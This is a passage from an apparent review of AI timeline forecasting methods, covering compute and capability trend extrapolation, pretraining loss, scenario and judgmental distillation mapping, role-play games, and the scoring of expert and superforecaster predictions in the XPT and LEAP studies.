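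Ryan Carey argued in *Interpreting AI Compute Trends*, written for AI Impacts in 2018, that rising costs would limit how long the trend could last. He estimated that the price of computing fell tenfold every four to 12 years, so the cost of the largest training runs was rising tenfold in little more than a year. He thought the trend could last between 3.5 and 10 years, depending on how much anyone would pay, with the upper end requiring spending on the scale of a major national project. Amodei and Hernandez had also expected cost to limit the trend eventually.

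#### What happened to the trend

In 2024 Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. The table extends both rates over ten years.

| | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 chart | 3.5 months | about 11-fold | about 21 billion-fold |
| Epoch AI's measurement | 5 to 6 months | 4- to 5-fold | 1 million- to 10 million-fold |

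The slower rate is still very fast, but after a decade it leaves compute 2,000 to 20,000 times lower than the line the respondents saw. Farmer and Lafond's formula helps explain how such a large gap could arise. With about six years of data and a ten-year horizon, τ is 10 and τ²/m is about 17, so most of the expected error comes from uncertainty about the slope. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program near the right-hand end of the chart, also made the trend steeper because its training run was exceptionally large for 2017.

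Some respondents may have been less wrong than this suggests. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe the question as about "continuing exponential increases in computational resources", without giving a rate. Anyone who read it that way and expected fast exponential growth has been right so far. Because of the wording, we can't tell these respondents from those who expected 34 doublings.

Respondents were more divided on the survey's other compute question, of how much faster AI would progress if every researcher had unlimited computing power. While 51.2% expected the pace to at least double, nearly half expected less, which is hard to reconcile with compute being the main constraint on AI progress.

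### Capability trends that bent upwards

Extrapolation can also underestimate progress. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before, and that the pace changed around April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, sped up by about 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A straight line drawn in early 2024 would have given forecasts that were much too low.

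Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a more careful test, fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability. Three used straight lines: a single line, a line with a possible bend, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The other five curved upwards, and the most extreme reached infinity on a finite date. The team fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions of later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the next six months.

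Three of the four measures had clearly accelerated: the capabilities index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models predicted these three best, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several upward curves predicted them nearly as well, so the data don't determine the growth rate. The fourth measure, from a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI points out that the other three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training.

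None of the five curved options could bend downwards, so this test compared steady progress only with faster progress and left out an S-shaped curve that levels off. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) had fitted an S-curve to METR's data and concluded that its steepest point had already passed. An S-curve and an exponential can fit a short stretch of data about equally well yet give completely different forecasts for the next few years. Later results have gone against the S-curve. In METR's fourth-quarter capability update in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still saw fast progress on skills that matter for AI research, though they found those skills increasingly difficult to test. The Epoch index also showed no sign of levelling off.

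The index's overall trend can hide differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist later split the index by company. OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Because each company held the lead in turn, the overall trend looks as if the whole industry had sped up. On this account, the recent change may be a one-off gain from training reasoning models, which reached Anthropic later. If so, it gives little reason to expect another doubling.

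The unit of measurement can also distort a trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated METR's time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A series of models could appear to accelerate between three and 30 minutes even if their underlying ability rose steadily.

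Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if the people timed on harder tasks were more skilled, and the public data aren't enough to check whether they were.

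### The break in pretraining loss

Companies train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text, and later stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Pretraining loss measures how badly the pretrained model predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = −average of log(probability the model gave to the word or word fragment that came next).

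This loss is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed it as a shared measure of progress. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge body of data. He published the losses of OpenAI's own models to support his case.

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, analysed the loss figures with colleagues in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). They covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's code, and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logs, perplexity fell by about 2%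 a year before that date and about 14% a year after it.

More compute at the usual rate wouldn't produce this. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that

loss ∝ C^(−0.05),

where C is training compute, as long as model size and data grow suitably with it. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the loss by about 11% of its current level. When compute grows at a steady rate, the loss curve gradually flattens. A sharp downward bend needs much faster growth in compute, more efficient training or a change in what the numbers measure.

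With only thirteen models, the size of the bend is open to dispute. METR now estimates a fourfold to tenfold acceleration, depending on the fit, according to an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports his concern with scepticism, but notes that the test sample was small and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into fragments partway through the series.

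gw (2026) argues for a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem in early 2026 and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the earlier slope was unusually low and the new one won't last. Anthropic's data fit this explanation reasonably well. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its earlier curve was never as flat as OpenAI's.

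Loss has also not reliably tracked ability. It barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model could do far more. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. When loss started dropping steeply in early 2026, METR found no matching break in the Epoch index. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use extra text when answering, which can raise test scores with little change in loss. A forecaster who relied on loss alone would have expected too little progress before 2026 and perhaps too much after it.

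### Compute alone or several indicators

There are good practical reasons to use compute as the main indicator. It can be measured in the same unit across very different models, and outsiders can estimate it from chips and training times without a company's cooperation. Chip factories and data centres take years to build, so forecasters can partly foresee future supply. Scaling laws relate compute to a measured result, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods which exploit more computation have repeatedly beaten those built on human knowledge. Compute-based timeline models also estimate how much compute advanced AI would need, which gives forecasters a possible endpoint for the trend.

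These reasons support treating compute as a necessary input more than they support using it alone. A count of calculations misses the efficiency gains Patel and Han describe. A METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase prefers loss to compute for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was writing about whether companies should agree to limits based on loss. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that such a limit would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. That would also be a problem for forecasters, because loss would stop tracking companies'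 progress once they had a reason to limit improvements in it.

Using several indicators makes it easier to see which part of training has changed. In 2024, loss was flat while test scores rose, which pointed to reinforcement learning. Falling loss and steady test scores in early 2026 pointed to pretraining instead. Averaging the indicators would have hidden both changes. Indicators can also agree because they share a flaw. The Epoch index and METR's time horizon both began rising faster in 2024, but both depend on tests that people chose with current models in mind, and a flaw common to those tests could distort both trends.

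## Combining trends, expert judgment and scenarios

Trend lines and expert surveys usually produce dates. Some technology forecasters think a date alone is inadequate, because planners also need to know what kind of AI to expect, what has to happen first and which news should change the forecast. Gruetzemacher took this view in his 2019 framework paper, calling AI forecasts "solely in the form of timelines" undesirable.

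His argument starts from the fact that nobody in 2019 knew how to build human-level AI. It might come from a single general algorithm or from many components working together, and a collection of narrower services might transform society first. A government that has only a forecast date can't know which of these to prepare for.

Forecasters combined trends with expert judgment long before they turned to AI. In trend-impact analysis, which came out of RAND in the 1960s, a forecaster extends a historical trend and then adjusts it for events that could disrupt it. Cross-impact analysis also accounts for how those events affect one another. For example, a chip shortage might lower the probability of a new data centre. Other planners used scenarios, which are written stories about possible futures, instead of calculations. Royal Dutch Shell made scenario planning famous during the 1973 oil crisis,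 when it helped the company do much better than its competitors. But a conventional exercise produces only two to eight scenarios, too few to cover the many possible routes to advanced AI.

### Drawing the routes as a network

*Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) describes an earlier, failed attempt to agree on one route to human-level AI (HLAI). At a 2009 workshop, 13 specialists tried to write a roadmap, but they tended to favour routes that suited their own research. They ended up with seven loosely connected milestones, from learning to play video games in general to passing an employment test. The organisers compared the problem to a mountain with many ways up, where nobody at the bottom can see which is easiest.

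Gruetzemacher and Paradice wanted to keep all the routes and draw them as a network. They used the term "scenario mapping" for techniques that set no fixed limit on the number of scenarios and link them with arrows from cause to effect. They found three such techniques in the planning literature.

The first is scenario network mapping, which Dennis List developed in the 2000s. Participants build event trees, with an event in the middle, its causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right, and then join the trees. Anyone can break an item down into a smaller network when it needs more detail. Participants in a typical workshop generate several hundred scenarios and keep 30 to 50.

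*Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) adapted this into four sessions totalling about 16 hours, ideally with 15 to 20 experts. In the first session, groups list recent milestones in AI, vote on them with stickers and build event trees for those with the most votes. In the second, one group works forward from today's technologies while another works backward from different visions of AGI. In the third, the participants join the two halves, remove weak items and look for gaps. In the last, they finalise the map and add milestones that would show progress along each route. The finished map has no dates or probabilities. Gruetzemacher and Paradice had held one development workshop, with early-career AGI researchers.

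Cognitive maps are simpler. The political scientist Robert Axelrod introduced them in the 1970s to diagram people's beliefs about causes, with concepts as points and causal relations as arrows. They help a group see where its members disagree, but they can't be used to calculate anything.

Bart Kosko made them computable in the 1980s. In his fuzzy cognitive maps, each concept has a value between 0 and 1 and each arrow has a weight, which is negative if one thing holds another back. In a common version,

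new value of concept i = f(w₁ᵢx₁ + w₂ᵢx₂ + … + wₙᵢxₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the current values of the concepts, w₁ᵢ to wₙᵢ are the weights of the arrows leading to concept i, and f keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose a map has a negative arrow from "export controls" to "cheap chips" and a positive one from "cheap chips" to "large training runs". Raising the first value lowers the second at the next step and the third at the step after that. The steps aren't years and the values aren't probabilities, so this still doesn't produce a timeline.

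### Judgmental distillation mapping

Gruetzemacher designed judgmental distillation mapping to put probable dates on a network. A team reduces a large mass of forecasts to a small graph, usually of six to 20 technologies, in roughly these steps:

1. The team collects historical data, statistical forecasts, expert forecasts and scenarios. The scenarios can come from interviews, a mapping workshop or an earlier round.
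2. It divides the material into manageable portions and writes separate questions for each expert.
3. In interviews and questionnaires, the experts comment on the forecasts and on how the technologies depend on one another.
4. The team merges their answers into one graph, with arrows from each technology to those it makes possible.
5. Forecasters date the earliest technologies directly, for example with a Delphi study, a prediction market or superforecasters. They need a full probability distribution for each technology.
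6. A computer works out the later dates by Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random date for each early technology from its distribution, follows the arrows to get the other dates, and repeats this many times.

Gruetzemacher included the simulation because he didn't think Delphi studies, markets or superforecasters could directly predict when the later technologies would arrive. The graph can have several endpoints, such as human-level AI and a broad set of AI services, so the team doesn't have to decide in advance which will come first. The sample map in his paper uses randomly assigned dates and is not a forecast.

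### A small map with three precursors

The following map is invented for illustration. Its endpoint is an automated chemistry laboratory that can design and run its own experiments. The laboratory needs three precursor technologies, each with a 50% chance of arriving on an early date and a 50% chance of arriving on a late one.

| Precursor | Early date | Late date |
|---|---|---|
| Software that plans experiments | 2028 | 2030 |
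| A simulator that predicts reactions | 2029 | 2033 |
| Robot hands that can handle glassware | 2030 | 2036 |

Arrows run from all three to the laboratory, and engineers need two years to combine them, so

laboratory date = latest precursor date + 2 years.

If the three dates are independent, there are eight equally likely combinations. The laboratory arrives in 2032 in two of them, in 2035 in another two and in 2038 in the remaining four. It therefore has an even chance of arriving by 2035.

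Suppose the robotics engineers report that they will miss the early date, so the hands will arrive in 2036 and the laboratory in 2038, whatever happens to the other two technologies. Each further year of delay to the hands would add a year to the final date. Delaying the planning software from 2028 to 2030 wouldn't affect the final date, because the hands arrive in 2030 at the earliest. A planner with this map knows to watch the robotics, which she couldn't have learned from the 2035 date alone.

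The result depends heavily on the arrows. If chemists find a way to do without the robot hands, the even-odds date moves from 2035 to 2032, even with the same forecast for every precursor. The result also depends on the assumption that the three technologies arrive independently. If they all depend on the same funding, they may all come early or all come late, and the chance of a laboratory by 2032 rises from 25% to 50%.

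### The yearly loop and the plans

Gruetzemacher's holistic framework places this method in a continuing cycle. He considered publication and patent data, other indicators, interviews and surveys more or less essential. He considered mapping workshops, Delphi studies, prediction markets and superforecasters optional, and left comparison of the last three to later research.

After each round, the team uses the experts' comments and updated indicators to write better forecasting targets for the next round and revise old forecasts. In the laboratory example, the delay might lead the team to split "robot hands" into touch sensors and motors and ask different specialists about each. Gruetzemacher thought one round a year might be realistic.

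Planners also use the results of each round. The technology map leaves out politics, economics and social change, so planners add these through scenarios. They write three or four broad stories for politicians and the public, and a detailed scenario network for their own use. They might keep the network private if it contains sensitive information. They can then rehearse decisions in a role-play game. Gruetzemacher thought the planning half of the work did not need AI experts.

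### The trials in the 2020 dissertation

In his 2020 dissertation, Gruetzemacher tried a survey, interviews, bibliometric analysis and a Delphi study, and demonstrated two new scenario mapping techniques. He reported forecasts from two of the techniques he tried. He found that questioning leading specialists in different branches of AI gave significant insights into future progress. He concluded more broadly that forecasting a technology as complex as transformative AI requires combining statistics, judgment and scenarios.

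As far as Gruetzemacher knew, nobody had demonstrated a holistic forecasting framework in any field before his dissertation. The research agenda that he and his colleagues posted a month later still described his framework as untried in practice, so the dissertation had probably demonstrated its parts without running the whole yearly cycle. Even the parts took a lot of work. *Ross Gruetzemacher*, a profile from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, mentions travel to more than 25 AI conferences in 12 countries for the doctorate.

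### Experts, arrows and accuracy

Gruetzemacher accepted that some readers would dismiss the method because it needs so many experts. It also needs skilled forecasters to divide up the material, write the questions and combine the answers. He suggested paying the experts, or adding a workshop to a conference they already attend and covering their lodging. AI companies could ask their own staff to take part, and junior forecasters could do most of the routine work.

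Other organisers have managed something comparable. For INTERAX, a commercial scenario method, they used a continuing Delphi study with close to 500 experts to maintain a database of about 100 possible events and 50 trends. But even a well-funded study can have an unbalanced sample. A company that relies on its own researchers, for example, will mostly hear from people who share its approach to building AI.

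The arrows are a harder problem because they are opinions. The team decides which evidence each expert sees and how to merge conflicting answers, and Gruetzemacher acknowledged that this leaves a lot to the team's judgment. He argued that relying on experts is also a strength, since statistical methods alone are inadequate for unprecedented events. That is a good argument for using judgment somewhere in the process, but it doesn't show that a particular arrow is right. The 2009 workshop failed because specialists disagreed about the route, and they are likely to disagree again when a team has to reduce hundreds of scenarios to 20 technologies or fewer.

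Drawing the arrows at least lets other people dispute them. A team could run the simulation several times with different experts' arrows and publish all the results. Readers could then see how much the experts' disagreement affects the final date, and would know not to trust a single date if the results differed by decades.

Hybrid methods have also not been shown to improve accuracy. The agenda's panel gave them its highest score for importance, but that score reflected the panel's opinion of their promise. Gruetzemacher proposed a pilot with targets one to three years away, then a full-scale version if the early forecasts did well. If the forecasts did no better than those from existing methods, he wanted researchers to consider whether the map had still helped people plan.

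A pilot like this would mainly test the Delphi panel or the prediction market, because the technologies due within three years are mostly those at the start of the map, which forecasters date with ordinary methods. The map's arrows would remain untested until enough of the later technologies had arrived, unless the team tried the method on something that develops faster, as Gruetzemacher also suggested. His fallback is reasonable for a planning tool, but a map can help people plan even if its dates are badly wrong.

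### Preparing for rare events

People often argue for scenarios because they can raise events that forecasters would otherwise miss. In *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, Goodwin and Wright (2010) compared statistical models, expert judgment, analogies with past cases, prediction markets, Delphi and scenario planning as ways to anticipate unlikely events that would have large effects. They also examined decomposition, in which people break a hard question into easier parts, as Gruetzemacher's method does. They found all the methods problematic for this purpose.

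In their view, people can use decision theory to choose sensibly even when the range of possible outcomes is wide, as long as they can attach well-calibrated probabilities to those outcomes. The main difficulty arises when nobody can produce such probabilities or measure how well calibrated they are. Both problems are common with unprecedented events, and they also affect the later dates on a map of AI technologies. A simulation can produce a precise-looking curve for AGI, but its calibration depends on arrows in the map that nobody has been able to check.

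Goodwin and Wright saw two ways to prepare for surprises. One is for an organisation to protect itself against bad ones while staying able to benefit from good ones. A hospital with paper backups, for example, can keep working through a cyberattack it did not predict. The other is to make people challenge their own thinking by adding devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry to a Delphi study or scenario exercise. In dialectical inquiry, people build a rival plan on opposing assumptions, then debate the two plans.

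The second remedy suits scenario mapping. A group that works backward from a vision of AGI it considers unlikely may notice a precursor that everyone else has ignored. The map is therefore worth building even if nobody trusts its dates, and working backward doesn't require the long simulation.

### Tournaments that also generate questions

Tetlock's full-inference-cycle tournaments are the other main framework of this kind. Participants compete both to write questions that shed light on a larger issue and to answer them. As in Gruetzemacher's loop, what they learn from one round can lead to better questions in the next.

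Gruetzemacher's team interviews experts and decides how their views fit together, whereas in Tetlock's design a tournament organiser can score participants on questions that resolve and give more weight to those who do well. This checks their accuracy, at least for the near future, but participants still have to judge whether a question about next year has much to do with AGI.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on extreme risks rewarded participants for accuracy and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This gave forecasters an incentive to share useful information that a prediction market doesn't offer.

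### Role-play since 2020

Little follow-up has been published. In a 2025 article in *Futures*, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher and three colleagues called foresight work on catastrophic risks from advanced AI limited, and the five works they cited on this point all dated from 2019 or 2020. They saw more recent interest in scenarios, citing a 2023 paper by the economist Anton Korinek, but considered their own study the first to report results from using games to anticipate AI futures.

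In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) described early versions of their game, Intelligence Rising, which they had tested at more than 30 events with three to 70 participants. At first, players took whatever actions they liked, and a facilitator decided what happened. In a later, more structured version, eight players represented the American and Chinese governments and the companies Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, they negotiated and then assigned a limited supply of AI talent to research projects, with one die for each unit of talent. They had to complete earlier technologies before starting later ones.

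This "technology tree" closely resembles a scenario map. The arrows are fixed in advance, and the dice make the dates uncertain. But the players can also change the speed of progress by fighting over chips or agreeing to a pause, decisions that a map limited to technology leaves out.

Avin and colleagues argue that role-play suits problems in which the outcome depends on several parties in conflict and large changes are likely. They cite experiments in which both experts and novices were very poor at forecasting decisions in conflicts when they only imagined being the other person. People who acted out the roles and interacted came much closer to the real decisions. These results support using role-play to explore how governments might respond to one another, but not using it to estimate when a technology will arrive.

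The 2025 article covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. The three senior facilitators took part in a structured session on what they had learned. Theft of AI models or secret algorithms was among the most common events. In around a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, which led to the seizure of Taiwan's advanced chip factories.

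That proportion depends on the rules the designers wrote and on who played, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of an invasion. The facilitators noticed that players, mostly from the United States and Europe, were much more comfortable representing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. Even American players had trouble switching between a Democratic and a Republican president. The games are better evidence of what informed people think of trying under pressure, including moves that a panel of AI researchers might never mention.

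When the designers built the game in 2019, they made technology advance faster than their own median forecasts. They wanted players to consider that progress might be quicker than they expected, and a shorter period also kept the world's politics familiar. Gruetzemacher and his colleagues later found, to their chagrin, that the game's faster pace had been more accurate than their forecasts. They had spent years thinking about AI but had still expected slower progress than occurred. This isn't evidence that role-play can predict technology, because the designers chose the speed as a teaching device.

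## Checking forecasts of AI against what happened

To measure how good a forecast was, researchers need a clear outcome, a rule that turns the forecast and the outcome into a score, and a baseline to compare the score with. Few AI forecasts from before about 2020 allow all of this. Since then, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a large tournament and a continuing panel, both designed to be scored, and enough of their questions have resolved to give some early results.

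### How to score a forecast

For yes-or-no questions, the usual rule is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, then

Brier score = (p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. Researchers average the scores over many questions.

In 2022 the institute asked forecasters when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. As forecasts of a yes-or-no event, these would score

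superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95
domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25. If AI had fallen short, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007, and both groups would have looked like excellent forecasters.

The Brier score makes the two groups look almost equally wrong, although the experts had thought the result nearly four times as likely. A logarithmic score separates them more. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, which is about 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts. But this penalty has no upper limit, so a single confident mistake can ruin a forecaster's score over a long record.

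Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely and reports the probability r. Her expected Brier score is

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r²,

which is lowest at r = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. If she exaggerated and reported 100%, she would expect 0.30.

A score also needs a baseline. On questions about rare disasters, someone who always answers 0% will score almost perfectly until a disaster happens. Researchers therefore compare forecasters with simple rules, such as assuming that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue.

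### The record of older forecasts

Most old predictions of AI consist of a date with no probability, so reviewers cannot calculate a Brier score for them. Reviewers instead have to decide for themselves what counts as a success, and their results depend heavily on that decision.

The best-known review is Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), which analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The predictions differed widely, and the most common ones put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. Since human-level AI had not arrived, the predictions whose dates had passed had all failed and the rest were still open, so none could count as a success. Armstrong and Sotala instead compared the open predictions with the failed ones and found them similar, which is a reason to distrust the open predictions but does not measure their accuracy.

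Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. AI Impacts later traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed. The wide disagreement among the predictions doesn't depend on that comparison.

Reviews of forecasts about other technologies can draw on more outcomes. Carie Mullins and her colleagues at the Tauri Group, an American analysis firm, checked old forecasts for the US Department of Defense and published some of the results in a 2013 article, led by Shannon Fye, in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. They tested nine features of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

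Forecasts drawn from experts did best when the team counted how many of the predicted events had happened at all, but quantitative methods did best when it also considered timing. This favours statistical methods for AI timelines, provided that a suitable indicator exists. The forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Those about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but the team couldn't tell why from its data.

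Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti reached a more favorable conclusion in the same journal in 2018. They had expert assessors use published sources to judge how far forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 had come true. The forecasts were quite accurate overall, but those about gathering and processing information did much better than those about physical effects, such as the effects of new weapons.

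Kott and Perconti's result is compatible with Armstrong and Sotala's. Assessors who judge how far a forecast has come true can give credit to a prediction that was roughly right, but a missed date for human-level AI gets none. Military planners were also mostly predicting better versions of equipment that already existed. The study is good evidence that people can foresee how a known technology will develop over 20 to 30 years, but weaker evidence that they can foresee inventions that nobody knows how to build.

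### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided most of these problems by setting its questions in advance. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known outcomes by mid-2025.

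Four outcomes concerned what AI systems could do. The table shows the probability that each group gave to the result that AI achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
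| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four. Their averages shouldn't be compared with 100%, because a benchmark score can take many values and even a very good forecaster won't give a high probability to the exact result. If the percentages are the chances forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the one achieved, as seems likely, a well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50% over many questions, so 9.7% should be compared with 50%.

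The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million. A general tendency to expect slow technological progress therefore doesn't explain the participants' errors on AI.

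#### Overall accuracy

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields did about equally well. The tournament's most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants failed to beat either of two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Predicting no change works very well for the use of nuclear weapons, but it would have been a poor forecast of scores on the MATH benchmark. The result is a reason for caution about individual judgement, but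 it doesn't show that extending the trend would have forecast AI progress better than the participants did.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but no evidence that it beat the trend.

#### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to settle long-run disagreements. If the people who were right about 2025 agreed about 2100, a government might reasonably give their view more weight. The institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was significant.

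Participants with very different views of the distant future did about equally well on questions about the near future, but this doesn't prove that short-run skill is irrelevant to the long run. Their scores were fairly similar, which made a relationship hard to detect, and only a minority of the 38 questions were about AI. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

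### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A one-time tournament can't show how people change their minds, so in June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to ask the same people new questions roughly every month and repeat some questions annually. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and the first three rounds, or "waves".

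By then 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. The institute pays experts up to $2,000 a year to take part, and also gives prizes for accuracy and well-argued reasons. Large prizes for only the top few can encourage people to exaggerate their forecasts.

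Open Philanthropy and a donor named Craig Falls fund the panel. The methods come mostly from academic research on how to elicit and score people's judgements, and the 23 authors include Tetlock and professors at Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Like the AI Impacts survey, the panel therefore belongs to both bodies of work on AI timelines.

Murphy and colleagues checked whether effective altruists were overrepresented among respondents. They counted anyone who had funding ties to the movement or whose work focused on AI safety as affiliated. By this broad definition, 28% of respondents were affiliated, compared with 14% of the people the team had originally meant to survey. Staff of the top AI companies were underrepresented, at 8% instead of 18%. Reweighting the responses to match the original list made no meaningful difference to the main results. Reweighting corrects only for characteristics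 the team could observe, so respondents might still differ from other experts in their interest in forecasting or their confidence about AI.

#### Forecasts of quantities

Many LEAP questions ask for a number instead of a probability. Panelists usually give three values: a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. Suppose a panelist gives x as the value below which the outcome should fall with probability q, and the outcome turns out to be y. The penalty is

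q(y − x) if y is at or above x,
(1 − q)(x − y) if y is below x.

For a median, q is ½, so the penalty is half the size of the error in either direction. For a 25th percentile, the penalty for an estimate that is too high is three times as large as for one that is too low by the same amount. This gives panelists a reason to set the 25th percentile at the value they think the outcome has a one-in-four chance of falling below.

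An early test came from the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute treats 33% as the lowest possible outcome for the question, so the penalty on the 2026 median, which is half the gap between the forecast and the outcome, will be at least 9.5 points.

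The forecast error is large, but one reader of the results pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems.

The panel's answers also show how much experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each expert's three values and split the total variation into two parts:

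total variance = average of each expert's own variance + variance of the experts' mean forecasts.

Each part accounted for about half. An average forecast from the panel therefore doesn't show how uncertain individual experts were or how widely they disagreed. For example, the median expert forecast that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, but a quarter of experts gave median forecasts of 9% or less and another quarter gave 30% or more.

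#### Votes reported as probabilities

One of the panel's most quoted results rested on a misreading of its own question. The first wave described three levels of AI capability for the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI could write a prize-winning novel and compress years of research into days or weeks. The first version of the white paper reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

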